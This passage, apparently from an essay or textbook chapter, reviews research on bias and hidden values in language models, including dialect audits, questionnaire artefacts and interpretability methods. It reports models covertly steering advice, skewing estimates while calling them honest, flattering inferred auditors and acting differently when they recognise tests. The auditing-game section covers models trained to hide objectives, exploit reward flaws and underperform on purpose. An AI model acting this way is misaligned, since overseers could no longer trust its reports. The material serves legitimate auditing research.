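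A real difference still needs interpreting. A name can suggest someone's age or class as well as their race, so changing only the name may change several cues at once. The same behaviour can also have different causes, so an audit may show that a cue matters without showing why.

### One message in two dialects

People may not admit to prejudice against an accent, or even know they have it. Sociolinguists therefore developed the matched-guise test, which *Aligning to What?* (2025) traces to work by Lambert and colleagues in 1960. Participants hear the same passage in two accents, or "guises", and answer questions about the speakers.

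Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted the test to language models in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They took 2,019 tweets in African American English and their translations into standard American English, such as "I be so happy" and "I am so happy". They put each version into a prompt like "a person who says … tends to be" and recorded the probability the model assigned to words such as "intelligent" and "lazy". No prompt mentioned race. They also tested unmatched tweets in the two dialects, because real applicants differ in what they write about as well as how they write.

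Twelve models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, tended to match speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. They linked these speakers least with jobs such as psychologist, professor and economist, and most with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7 per cent of the time when it was in African American English and 62.1 per cent when it was in standard English. When the crime was first-degree murder, they chose the death penalty 27.7 per cent of the time for African American English and 22.8 per cent for standard English. A real court would have other evidence, so these figures show that dialect can change a model's verdict but not how much it would matter beside that evidence.

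Neither a general bias against dialects nor one against errors could adequately explain the stereotypes. Hofmann and colleagues tested both explanations, using texts in other dialects, including Appalachian English, and texts containing random errors.

Hofmann and colleagues also compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained further using human feedback. On a scale from −2 to 2, the adjectives that the model linked to African Americans when asked about them directly improved from 0.22 to 1.05. The adjectives it linked to the dialect went only from −1.15 to −1.03, a change that could easily be chance. The researchers conclude that human feedback hides the racism without reducing it. They tested only one pair of models with nine prompts, so they could have missed a modest improvement. Their explanation is plausible, though. They point out that common human-feedback datasets had no examples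 that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally.

All of these models are now old. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) ran similar tests on 19 models, including GPT-5, between January and March 2026. He wrote 35 short texts in both dialects and asked the models yes-or-no questions about them. All 19 models were less likely to call the African American English version professional (by 77 percentage points on average) and its writer hireable (by 31 points).

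The first of these gaps is larger but easier to excuse. A model that answers "no" when asked whether a text sounds professional may be correctly reporting what many employers think, much as a dictionary can label a word informal. The hiring question calls for a recommendation, so a model that gives the same answer there is using the employers' prejudice as its standard.

Törnberg also put different names into otherwise identical biographies. All 19 models rated people with Black names as slightly more hireable than people with White names, by an average of 3 points, although 18 of them rated the same people as less self-disciplined. He suspects that developers corrected the bias that auditors most often look for and left the rest. He did not compare models before and after such a correction, so his explanation remains a guess, but it fits what Hofmann and colleagues found. *Dialect vs Demographics*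 (2026) suggests a possible mechanism, citing research by Mire and colleagues in which the learned reward functions used in post-training often scored texts in African American English lower than other texts.

The format of the test also affects how much bias it finds. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate the same 2,019 pairs of tweets for traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The gap between the dialects grew when the models saw both versions together, which is closer to what the retailer's model does when it ranks applicants. The researchers then trained a model to give both versions the same score. This narrowed the gap for some traits when the model saw one tweet at a time, but did not reliably do so when it compared two.

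Naming the dialect in the prompt made the bias worse, which Kondapally and colleagues present as contradicting the earlier study by Hofmann and colleagues. But the earlier study asked the models about African Americans, while the new prompts labelled a tweet as African American English. A model could easily have learned to describe African Americans favourably and still be biased against the dialect.

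Audits that change only the name have produced less consistent results. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* reports a study by Vohra and Ravikiran, who preregistered 36 comparisons in hiring, lending and medical triage. None showed a statistically significant difference after correction for the number of tests. Without that correction, 36 independent tests of an unbiased model would have an 84 per cent chance of producing at least one "significant" result at the usual 5 per cent level. Asking the model to rank applicants instead of rating them had effects about as large as the demographic ones.

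### Advice that leans

Auditors can look for opinions in the same way. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) gave six models 220 questions with no correct answer, such as whether governments should cancel student debt and whether an employee should report a colleague's mistake. They wrote two opposing answers to each question and made each model choose between them six times, varying the order of the answers. They treated the side a model usually chose as its own position.

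The researchers then asked each model, in fresh conversations, to argue for a given side, to help the user think through a question that someone else faced, or to advise a user who faced it personally. In the last two cases, the user mentioned leaning towards one side. Two other language models scored each reply from −4 to 4, and the researchers set the signs so that a positive score meant the reply favoured the model's own position.

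Let *s* be the score when the user leans towards the model's position and *t* the score when the user leans against it. The model's own influence is (*s* + *t*)/2 and the user's influence is (*s* − *t*)/2. A model that always agrees with the user scores 4 and −4, so its own influence is 0 and the user's is 4. If a model scores 3 and −1, its own influence is 1 and the user's is 2, so it mostly follows the user but still shifts both scores towards its own position.

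All six models argued for a side almost perfectly when asked to, with the user's influence averaging 3.87 and the model's own close to 0. But when asked for help with a decision, they leaned towards their own positions. In the conversations about someone else's question, 46 per cent of replies criticised the user's view one-sidedly if the user disagreed with the model's position, compared with 16 per cent if the user agreed. The models pushed their positions more than four times as hard on moral questions as on public policy.

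On public policy, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.8-27B and Ministral 14B mostly went along with the user, while Grok 4.6 argued for its own position. Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B each avoided a verdict in about 88 per cent of replies, so an auditor who had read only their advice would have thought them equally neutral. But when forced to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73 per cent of the policy questions and Sonnet on only 4 per cent.

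Pradhan and colleagues call this steering covert because 85 per cent of the replies that criticised the user's view one-sidedly never stated an opinion as the model's own. Sonnet stated one in 42 per cent of such replies and Muse in none. These figures measure wording more than honesty, because by the same measure the models "disclosed" a view in 99 per cent of replies when arguing for whichever side the researchers had assigned. The 85 per cent figure therefore shows how often the models criticised a view without any sign that the criticism was an opinion, but not how often a stated opinion would have been the model's real one.

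Another, less sinister explanation for the leaning is that the model finds the arguments for one side stronger. It would then probably choose that side when forced to and use those arguments when giving advice, as a good human adviser would.

Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) avoid this difficulty in *Value Leakage* by varying something that can't affect the right answer. They asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user added that money would go to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold and to a bad cause if it wasn't, or the other way round. The threshold was the model's own median estimate without the note, so an unaffected model should have given an estimate that sent the money to the good cause half the time. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so about 90 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.6 about 58 per cent. In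 one run, the summary of Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning started at 54 million spots and worked down to 36 million, just under a threshold of 40 million, while describing the estimate as honest.

The donation clearly changed the estimates, but the value responsible is harder to identify. Concern for good causes can't explain why the bias was at or near its largest when the only stake was whether the user and a friend had to run 200 metres naked. The models may have been trying to spare the user embarrassment, or may have taken any mention of consequences as a hint about the answer the user wanted.

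Advice that leans one way may not change anyone's mind. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, randomly assigned voters to discuss a policy issue with a language model. Models instructed to argue one side shifted attitudes by more than 10 percentage points relative to models without such instructions. The uninstructed models had no detectable effect, and the result was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect that the researchers had said in advance would matter. This is reassuring about politics, but Pradhan and colleagues found the weakest leaning there, so moral advice may not be equally harmless.

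### What a questionnaire measures

Pradhan and colleagues use forced choices to find a model's position, and forced choices have a poor record. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) examined a popular online test with 62 political statements and four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Ten of the 12 earlier studies that gave the test to language models pressed them to pick an answer. Without that pressure, four of the ten models they tried never picked one. These models usually explained that an AI has no opinions, and often gave arguments for both sides.

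Small changes in wording also changed the answers. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" and disagreed when asked for its "view". Across ten such wordings, it contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 statements. Its overall result still fell in the test's left-libertarian quadrant every time, so its general leaning was consistent even though its exact position was not reliable.

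Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that reversing the order of the answer options often changed a model's responses by more than the typical difference between countries in the same survey. They also re-examined a claim by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. GPT-4o preferred some countries to others when it had to choose whose lives to favour, but when Khan and colleagues added a neutral option, it chose that option in every comparison.

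Because of this, Khan and colleagues warn against treating the first result as a deep bias in the model. The warning is fair, but the neutral answers don't show that the bias is absent. Someone who sincerely says that all lives are equal may still favour one group when only one hospital bed is left. The forced question is a better test for a system that has to allocate beds, while the open question is a better test for a chatbot that can decline to choose.

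Later models have the same problem. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) tested four models on six sets of questions and scored how consistently they answered, with 1 as perfect consistency. The score was 0.91 when the questions were paraphrased but 0.41 when the answer options were reordered. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) suggests one reason. Models trained on opinionated texts seemed to have learned a preference for certain numbers on the answer scale. When the researchers kept the numbers in place and reversed the answers beside them, the apparent change in the model's values usually reversed too.

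### What a stable value would look like

A real value should survive a question that turns the scale around. Someone who worries a lot will agree with "I worry about things" and disagree with "I keep my cool", whereas someone who just likes high numbers will agree with both. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, use this to separate a trait from a response bias. On a scale with midpoint *m*, they model each answer as

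answer = *m* + *k*(θ − *m*) + *b* + noise,

where θ is the trait and *b* is the bias. The key *k* is 1 for ordinary questions and −1 for reversed ones, so reversing a question flips the effect of the trait but not of the bias. Half the difference between the average answers to the two kinds of question therefore shows how far the trait is from the midpoint. Half their sum, minus *m*, gives the bias. On a scale from 1 to 5:

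| | "I worry about things" | "I keep my cool" | Trait | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worries a lot | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Prefers high numbers | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

A questionnaire with only the first kind of question would give these two respondents the same score. Meyer and colleagues gave a balanced personality test to 56 models and compared their results with those of 20,993 people. Scores on the worry questions and the reversed ones were negatively correlated among people (−0.82) but positively correlated among models (+0.68). Across the test's five traits, bias accounted for 81 to 90 per cent of the variation between models and 9 to 16 per cent of the variation between people.

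This is strong evidence against ranking models by personality but weaker evidence that models have no dispositions, because these percentages describe only how models differ from one another. A disposition that every model shares, such as the dialect penalty in all 19 models that Törnberg tested, would add nothing to them. Most of the sampled models were also open models with 70 billion parameters or fewer, and the ten proprietary models showed less bias.

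Aldahoul and colleagues found much more stable answers when they asked models to support or oppose particular policies. In the 2026 version of their study, they asked 43 models 92 survey questions in several wordings. Among the models that usually took a side, kappa, the measure of agreement beyond chance, averaged about 0.7 between the original wording and the alternatives. Shuffling the options in similar questions also made little difference, except to the smallest model. Concrete policies may be easier to answer consistently than abstract statements with four levels of agreement.

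A model's answers can be stable without fitting one ideology. Mistral Large gave liberal answers on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative ones on policing. Aldahoul and colleagues measured this kind of inconsistency by coding each conservative answer as 1 and each liberal answer as −1, then calculating the variance, which is 0 when all answers are on one side and 1 when they are evenly split. The models averaged 0.60, which corresponds to about 82 per cent of answers on one side. The median voter scored 0.79, or about 73 per cent. The typical model was therefore more consistent than the typical voter and about as consistent as strong partisans, although the study's title stresses inconsistency.

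The same study offers evidence on whether a chatbot's habits come from its training texts or from post-training. The researchers compared three models with their versions from before post-training. Those versions were mostly near the political centre, and all three models moved left after post-training, to around the position of strong Democrats.

A value should also carry over from a questionnaire to other tasks, but the results are mixed. In *STONIC* (2026), a model's approval of individual values predicted its choice between conflicting values in only 10 of 35 configurations. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models make the same choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad ranking of outcomes stayed the same, but the rates at which the models traded one outcome for another, such as lives in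 two regions, typically changed by a factor of about 2.5. This doesn't make the preferences meaningless, since people also write differently for a teacher and for Reddit, but it does mean that an auditor should test a model in the setting where people will use it.

### When the model recognises a test

The audit itself is a setting that can affect a model's answers, and auditors can't easily avoid it. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models the usual political questionnaires and confirmed that all six leaned left. They then added a sentence in which the user claimed to be a conservative Republican. The share of the most partisan questions on which the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats fell from 70 to 77 per cent to between 14 and 43 per cent. The answers changed much less when the user claimed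 to be a progressive Democrat.

When the researchers asked the models who was probably asking the original questions, 94 per cent of the replies named a researcher, pollster or academic, often because of the multiple-choice format. The models also predicted, 75 per cent of the time, that this person wanted the Democratic answer. Törnberg and Schimmel therefore think that audits partly measure how models accommodate the auditor. An auditor who reports only the first result describes how the model answers people who sound like pollsters. Törnberg and Schimmel acknowledge that a model's account of its reasons may be wrong, but the effect of the added sentence doesn't depend on that account.

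A model may also behave better because it recognises a test. When Betley and colleagues added a note that the giraffe question and others like it were part of an evaluation, the models' estimates became less biased on average. A recognisable audit could therefore underestimate how strongly a model's values affect its ordinary answers. Auditors can reduce this risk by copying real requests. They can't rule it out by checking whether the model mentions a test, because a model may recognise one without mentioning it.

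### Who chooses the cue

Auditors, like other critics, have to judge which differences in treatment are wrong. A model that prefers qualified applicants to unqualified ones treats two groups differently, but people don't call that bias. A measured gap becomes a criticism only when someone argues that the model should not treat the groups differently, for example that dialect should not count in hiring or that a company's chatbot should not favour the company. Auditors also have to think of the right cue to test. If Törnberg had tested only names and hiring, he would have reported that the models slightly favoured Black applicants. He tested dialect because linguists and social scientists had already shown that people discriminate by it.

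The audit adds evidence that a close reading of a few outputs can't provide. Hofmann and colleagues could answer the objection about non-standard English by testing Appalachian texts, and Vohra and Ravikiran could check whether name effects persisted in new comparisons. Anyone who doubts Törnberg's 31-point gap in hireability can download his code, write new sentence pairs and rerun the test.

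## What does looking inside a model add?

Törnberg's audit found that 19 models were less likely to call a writer hireable when the text was in African American English, but it couldn't show how the models got from the text to the answer. They might have recognised the dialect and marked it down, or reacted to individual words without representing the dialect. A researcher with access to a model's internals can try to tell these possibilities apart by studying its activations, the lists of numbers that its layers compute as it processes text.

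### Associations between words

Researchers first looked for social judgements inside much simpler systems, word embeddings such as word2vec and GloVe. These give each word one fixed list of numbers, learned from the words that appear around it, so words used in similar contexts get similar lists. Researchers treat the lists as vectors and measure the similarity of two words by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

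In 2017 Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan adapted a psychological test that infers people's associations from their reaction times. Their version compares, for example, a set of men's names and a set of women's names with a set of science words and a set of arts words. For each name *w*, let *s*(*w*) be its average similarity to the science words minus its average similarity to the arts words. The effect size is

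*d* = (mean *s* of men's names − mean *s* of women's names) / (standard deviation of *s* over all the names).

If the men's names average 0.05, the women's average −0.03 and the standard deviation is 0.05, then *d* is 1.6. To test whether chance could explain the gap, the researchers reshuffle the names between the two sets many times and count how often the new gap is at least as large as the original.

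Caliskan and colleagues found that word embeddings reproduced many human biases. *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2022) reports that male words such as "brother" and "grandfather" were closer to science words than female words were. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) reports that European-American names were closer to pleasant words than African-American names were. These effects may be smaller than they appear, since the test used to measure them systematically overestimates bias, according to a proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues cited in *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024).

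Caliskan and colleagues also found that the gender associations of occupation words correlated with real employment figures, which makes the biases harder to interpret. If "nurse" is close to "she" because most nurses are women, the embedding reflects a fact about the labour market. The association becomes a normative assumption when a system uses it to decide who should get a nursing job.

In 2016, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues had already proposed a way to remove this bias. They subtracted the list for "she" from the list for "he" and treated the result as a gender direction. They measured a word's bias by how far it lay along that direction. They then set this quantity to zero for every word except those gendered by definition, such as "mother", which removed the bias by their own measure.

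Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that most of the gender bias survived the correction. They took the 500 most male and 500 most female words from the original embedding and had an algorithm sort them into two clusters without telling it which were which. The clusters matched the words' original gender leanings 99.9 per cent of the time before the correction and 92.5 per cent afterwards. A classifier trained on 1,000 corrected words predicted the original leanings of 4,000 others with 89 per cent accuracy. "Nurse" no longer leaned towards "she", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", because removing the gender direction had barely changed the distances between ordinary words. Gonen and Goldberg concluded that the gender direction is a way to measure the bias but isn't what produces it. A program that screens résumés could still use the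 remaining clusters to learn a preference for men.

### The main methods in two dimensions

In a language model, the numbers depend on the whole text and not just on one word. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show how the methods work. Suppose the retailer's screener computes an activation *h* = (*x*, *y*) for each application, and a researcher records six of them:

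| Address | Activations | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Nearby (group A) | (1, 0), (3, 2), (5, 4) | (3, 2) |
| Distant (group B) | (0, 1), (1, 2), (2, 3) | (1, 2) |

The simplest way to look for the address is to subtract one average from the other:

*v* = mean(*h* | A) − mean(*h* | B) = (3, 2) − (1, 2) = (2, 0).

This difference-of-means direction depends only on *x*. It doesn't fully separate the groups because their *x* values overlap. The nearby applications have values of 1, 3 and 5, and the distant ones have values of 0, 1 and 2.

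A linear probe is a small model that learns to predict a label from activations. It predicts ŷ = θ · *h*, and training chooses the weights θ that minimise

Σ(label − θ · *h*)² + λ‖θ‖²,

where the second term discourages large weights. If nearby applications have the label +1 and distant ones −1, and λ is zero, the probe learns θ = (1, −1). It therefore computes *x* − *y*, which gives the right label for all six applications. The activations contain the address after all, although neither number gives it away alone.

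A successful probe doesn't show that the screener uses the address. To test that, the researcher can steer the model by replacing each activation with

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*,

where α sets the strength. With α = 1, a distant application at (1, 2) moves to (3, 2), the average position of the nearby ones. If the later layers compute an interview score of 3*x*, the score rises from 3 to 9, so this direction affects the ranking. If they compute 3*y*, the score stays at 6.

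The researcher can also try to remove the address by setting *x* to 2, halfway between the group averages, for every application. Both groups then average (2, 2), so the difference of means is zero. But the nearby applications still have *y* values of 0, 2 and 4, and the distant ones have 1, 2 and 3, so an application with a *y* of 0 or 4 must come from nearby. This is a small version of what Gonen and Goldberg found.

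All these methods require someone to label the examples first. A sparse autoencoder looks for directions without labels. It is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a combination of many possible features, most of them switched off. In the notation of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, with *h* for the activation, it computes

*a* = σ(*h*W_enc + b_enc) and ĥ = *a*W_dec + b_dec,

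and training minimises

loss = ‖*h* − ĥ‖² + λ‖*a*‖₁.

Here *a* lists the strength of each feature, σ is a function that can switch features off, and ĥ is the copy of *h* rebuilt from the features. The first part of the loss penalises a poor copy, and the second penalises the total strength of the features. Suppose the network has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). It could rebuild the activation (3, 3) from 3 units of the first and 3 of the second, for a total strength of 6, or from about 4.2 units of the third alone. The penalty is lower if it uses the third alone. A researcher would read the applications that activate this feature most, and might find that they all mention long bus journeys. According to Zhang and colleagues, these networks typically have 16 to 128 times as many features as the activation has numbers.

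### Political viewpoints

*Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models* (Kim, Evans and Schein, 2025) used probes to look for the American left–right axis in three open models, each with about 7 billion parameters. The researchers prompted each model to write a statement as each of 552 US politicians, then trained probes to predict the politicians' ideology scores, which political scientists calculate from voting records. Each probe used the output of one attention head, a component that carries information between words. The best probe in each model made predictions for politicians it hadn't seen that had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with their actual scores, where 1 is perfect agreement. When the researchers shuffled the scores, the correlation was about 0.15.

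To check whether the models had only memorised who is conservative, Kim and colleagues applied the same probes, without retraining, while the models wrote as 400 news outlets. The probes' predictions still correlated with independent ratings of the outlets' slant, with coefficients between 0.72 and 0.80. Shifting the models' activations along the probes' directions also made their statements on nine issues more liberal or more conservative.

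Finding a political direction inside a model doesn't show that the model holds a political assumption. One of the essays that Kim and colleagues analysed set out both sides of the immigration debate. The probe's readings were liberal while the model wrote the supporters' arguments and conservative while it wrote the opponents'. A fair essay would produce the same readings, because a model needs to represent both viewpoints to describe them. *Persona Perspectives* (2026) likewise reports that prompting a model to adopt a liberal or conservative viewpoint reorganises how it represents words. To find out whether the models favoured a side, Kim and colleagues had to rely on text the models wrote without steering, rather than on the probes. All three models leaned liberal according to GPT-4o's ratings of that text, which were checked against human raters.

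In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) studied one model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. When asked, the model named the right party for 64.4 per cent of the tweets. A probe on its 18th layer had an AUC of 0.945, meaning that a random Republican tweet would score higher than a random Democratic one 94.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. AUC is not the same as accuracy, but if each party's scores followed a bell curve, the gap Tam measured between their averages would allow a simple cut-off to sort about 83 per cent of tweets correctly. The model's activations therefore contain more information about an author's party than its answers do.

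The difference-of-means direction's AUC of only 0.715 doesn't imply that the model represents partisanship in several dimensions, though Tam takes it as a sign that it does. In the toy example, the difference of means has an AUC of 0.83, yet a probe that also uses a single direction scores a perfect 1. Tam's attempts to remove the partisan direction are better evidence. With that direction removed, the model described Bernie Sanders neutrally but still completed "Medicare for All would" with a conservative warning about physicians' autonomy. Some partisan content evidently lay elsewhere, or came back in later layers. Hu, Yang and colleagues also warn, in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, that a single political axis can mix up distinct concepts.

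The model called Medicare for All "more equitable and effective" when steered left. When steered right, it called the policy a nightmare for taxpayers and attributed the claim to a real Republican congressman, in a quotation that Tam couldn't trace to him. Steering also changed answers to questions that seem unrelated to party politics. Asked for the best places to move to, the model recommended Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle when steered left, and Oklahoma City, Omaha, Des Moines, Kansas City and Tulsa when steered right. Its advice about cars and home energy hardly changed. Looking inside the model has an advantage here, because an auditor with a political questionnaire probably wouldn't have thought to ask about moving house.

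Tam concludes that the model infers users' politics and answers accordingly. But Tam changed the activations directly, by 15 to 30 per cent of their size, so the steering experiments don't show how much an ordinary user's wording changes them. Törnberg and Schimmel found that models changed their answers when a user claimed to be a conservative Republican. Combining the two experiments would show whether the direction Tam steered along is responsible for those changed answers.

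### Moral categories

Political parties are a fairly narrow test. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for the five concerns in moral foundations theory, a psychological theory: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They studied seven base models and their seven post-trained versions. For each concern, they wrote or collected about 200 short scenarios and calculated a difference-of-means direction. They then checked these directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern.

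All five directions separated the posts in all seven base models, though some of the separation was slight because the threshold was an AUC of only 0.55. These categories therefore formed while the models were learning to predict text, before anyone trained them to behave well. Post-training then changed the categories differently in different model families. Care became more distinct in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, while all five concerns became less distinct in the smallest Qwen model. Researchers can compare versions of a model to tell roughly when it learned something, which is often impossible from its answers alone.

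Yu and colleagues also steered each model along each direction and gave it a moral questionnaire. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and concern, the score rose steadily as they steered harder and fell as they steered the other way. They repeated the experiment in four models using the ten sparse-autoencoder features closest to each direction. The features had at least as strong an effect as the broad direction in 17 of 20 comparisons. Some features were also more specific. For example, one Llama model had separate care features for physical suffering and emotional distress.

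Questionnaires are a weak measure of a model's values, as the tests with reversed questions showed. A push that only made a model agree with more statements might also raise its score. But Yu and colleagues found matching changes on two other measures, including the link psychologists have found in people between conservatism and a concern for loyalty, authority and sanctity. A general tendency to agree wouldn't easily explain those changes.

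The larger claim, that models do more than mimic moral language, is harder to establish, because a very good mimic would also need to tell an appeal to loyalty from an appeal to fairness. The experiments show that a model has these categories and that they can affect its answers. A critic who says that the model gives loyalty too little weight would also need to know how much weight it gives loyalty when nobody is steering it, in the kinds of decisions people actually ask it to make.

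### A bias that instructions did not remove

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked models whether to interview job applicants and changed only the details that signalled race or gender. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate. In a simple setting the instructions worked, and the racial gap in interview rates was under 2 percentage points in the four open models. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's name, location and description of its culture, the gap in one model, Mistral Small, grew to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

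The models consistently favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language on Meta's careers page was responsible, but the gaps remained when they deleted it. The models' written reasoning didn't reveal these preferences. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the signal of race or gender changed, but its reasoning never mentioned either.

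The researchers then edited the four open models from the inside. They ran the models on a separate set of invented scenarios, calculated the average activations for each group, and derived a direction *u* of length 1 for race and another for gender. At every layer and every word, they replaced the activation *h* with

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *u* − *b*)*u*,

where *b* is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along *u*. This is the step that set *x* to 2 in the toy example. It left gaps that were typically below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5.

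The edit also provided some evidence that the models were inferring race from applicants' colleges. In another experiment, Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added membership of a college's alumni network. Models favoured applicants linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. This might have reflected the colleges' prestige or location and not race, but the edit, which was built from explicit signals of race in unrelated scenarios, greatly reduced this gap too.

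This seems a more complete success than Bolukbasi's correction, but the two groups measured different things. Gonen and Goldberg tested whether gender could still be recovered from Bolukbasi's edited numbers, and found that it could. Karvonen and Marks looked at interview decisions, which mostly stopped depending on race or gender after their edit. A trace of race might well remain in the edited models and affect some task that nobody tested. The edit also lowered scores on a general knowledge test, by 0.1 percentage points in Mistral Small and by 3.7 in the smallest Gemma model.

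An ordinary outside audit first exposed the bias. Access to the models' internals then helped explain it and provided a remedy, but only for models whose developers had released their weights. Neither approach showed where in training the preference came from.

### Inside access against outside testing

Some researchers have compared the two approaches directly using auditing games, in which they train a model to have a secret behaviour and ask investigators to find it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and another group of colleagues hid an objective in a language model, which had learned to exploit flaws in how its training scored answers. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams that investigated the model found the objective. It contrasts this with a game by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, in which outside testing wasn't enough to identify models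 that were deliberately underperforming.

Four teams are too few to separate the value of a tool from the skill of the people using it, and nobody can replay a game once the players know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with an AI agent and built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to Russia's interests. They had trained the models not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and its results varied widely:

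| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Runs in which it found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text for the model to continue, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Messages that the model wrote in the role of the user | 53.2% |
| Opening words that the model had to continue | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools all work from the outside, using a second model to supply many varied prompts, though they require more control than an ordinary chat window gives. Steering made results worse because the "honest" models confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent then followed these false leads. On average, the tools that look inside the model helped slightly on the easiest group of models and slightly worsened results on those trained most strongly against confession.

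Sparse autoencoders did help in one case. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. With chat alone, the agent discovered this in one run out of 16. With a sparse autoencoder, it noticed features related to regulation and criticism of government, asked about them, and succeeded in eight runs. But it succeeded in 15 with two of the outside tools. In another case, the autoencoder found features about competitive programming in a model that cheated on coding tests, but the agent still had to come up with the right hypothesis and didn't.

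Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) explain part of this pattern in *Pando*. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions from ten labelled facts, a set-up much like the retailer's. Each model followed a secret rule that used between one and four of the facts. Some models had learned to explain their rule truthfully, some to give a false explanation, and some had no training in explanation. An investigator saw ten decisions and had to predict others.

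When the explanations were true, reading them worked at least as well as any tool that looks inside the model. When they were false or missing, the best of these tools improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. The best ones use gradients, which measure how much the decision would change if the model's numbers for a given fact changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues found that many readouts mostly reflected which facts were in the text, whether or not those facts affected the decision. *How to train your model organism* (2026) similarly reports a correlation of 0.79 between how readily a model states its planted bias and how often outside audits find it.

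Karvonen and Marks found hiring bias by changing the applicants' details, since they already suspected race and gender. They found it without inside access, even though the models' reasoning left out race and inside access seems like it should matter in such a case. They also needed that suspicion to build their directions, because a difference of means requires two labelled groups. A critic who uses probes or steering therefore still has to think of the right cue. Sparse autoencoders might remove that need, so their weak results in these games are disappointing.

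The games may also be unrepresentative. Nobody planted the dialect bias that Törnberg measured, and a bias learned from billions of sentences could be harder to find than one added by brief extra training. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours will help with natural ones.

### What the weights cannot contain

Better tools may well reverse these results, but even perfect tools would miss some assumptions, because not every assumption is in the model. Suppose researchers understood every calculation in the hospital software that used spending as a stand-in for medical need, including how each diagnosis and past bill raised a patient's score. They would find a program that predicted costs accurately, and nothing in it would look like a mistake.

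Suppose two hospitals buy the same software for predicting patients' medical spending. One uses it to find its sickest patients, and the other uses it to forecast its budget. The first hospital assumes that spending is a good measure of need, but the second does not. Their copies of the model are identical, so studying the model could not reveal an assumption that only one hospital makes. Obermeyer and colleagues found this assumption using evidence about the patients' health, not about the model.

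Looking inside the model could still have helped. If the manufacturer had kept the target variable secret, researchers who found that past bills dominated the score would have had good reason to suspect that the target was cost. A large language model also complicates the argument, because its training texts may include published criticism of using cost to measure need, so its weights could contain the objection as well as the practice. But a critic who extracted the objection from the model would have learned what other people had written, and would still have to check whether it applied to this hospital.

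Other assumptions differ in how much of them a model's weights can contain:

| Kind of assumption | Example | What the weights can contain |
|---|---|---|
| Learned association | A dialect counts against a job applicant | The association and its effect on the answer |
| Habit from post-training | Good advice always recommends compromise | The habit, but not why the raters rewarded it |
| Target variable | Spending measures medical need | The prediction of spending, but not the claim that it measures need |
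| Data collection | People without medical records can be left out | The effect on predictions, but not the missing people |
| Problem and use | The retailer's trouble is that it picks the wrong staff | Usually nothing |

Interpretability is strongest in the first row of the table, where reading documents helps critics least, because nobody decided on these associations or wrote them down. In later rows, more of the evidence lies with people and institutions. Tam makes a similar point, tracing the model's partisan behaviour to politically charged training text, training that aims to satisfy users, and a design that builds up a picture of the person asking. Each choice was defensible, and a researcher won't find any of them by looking inside the model.

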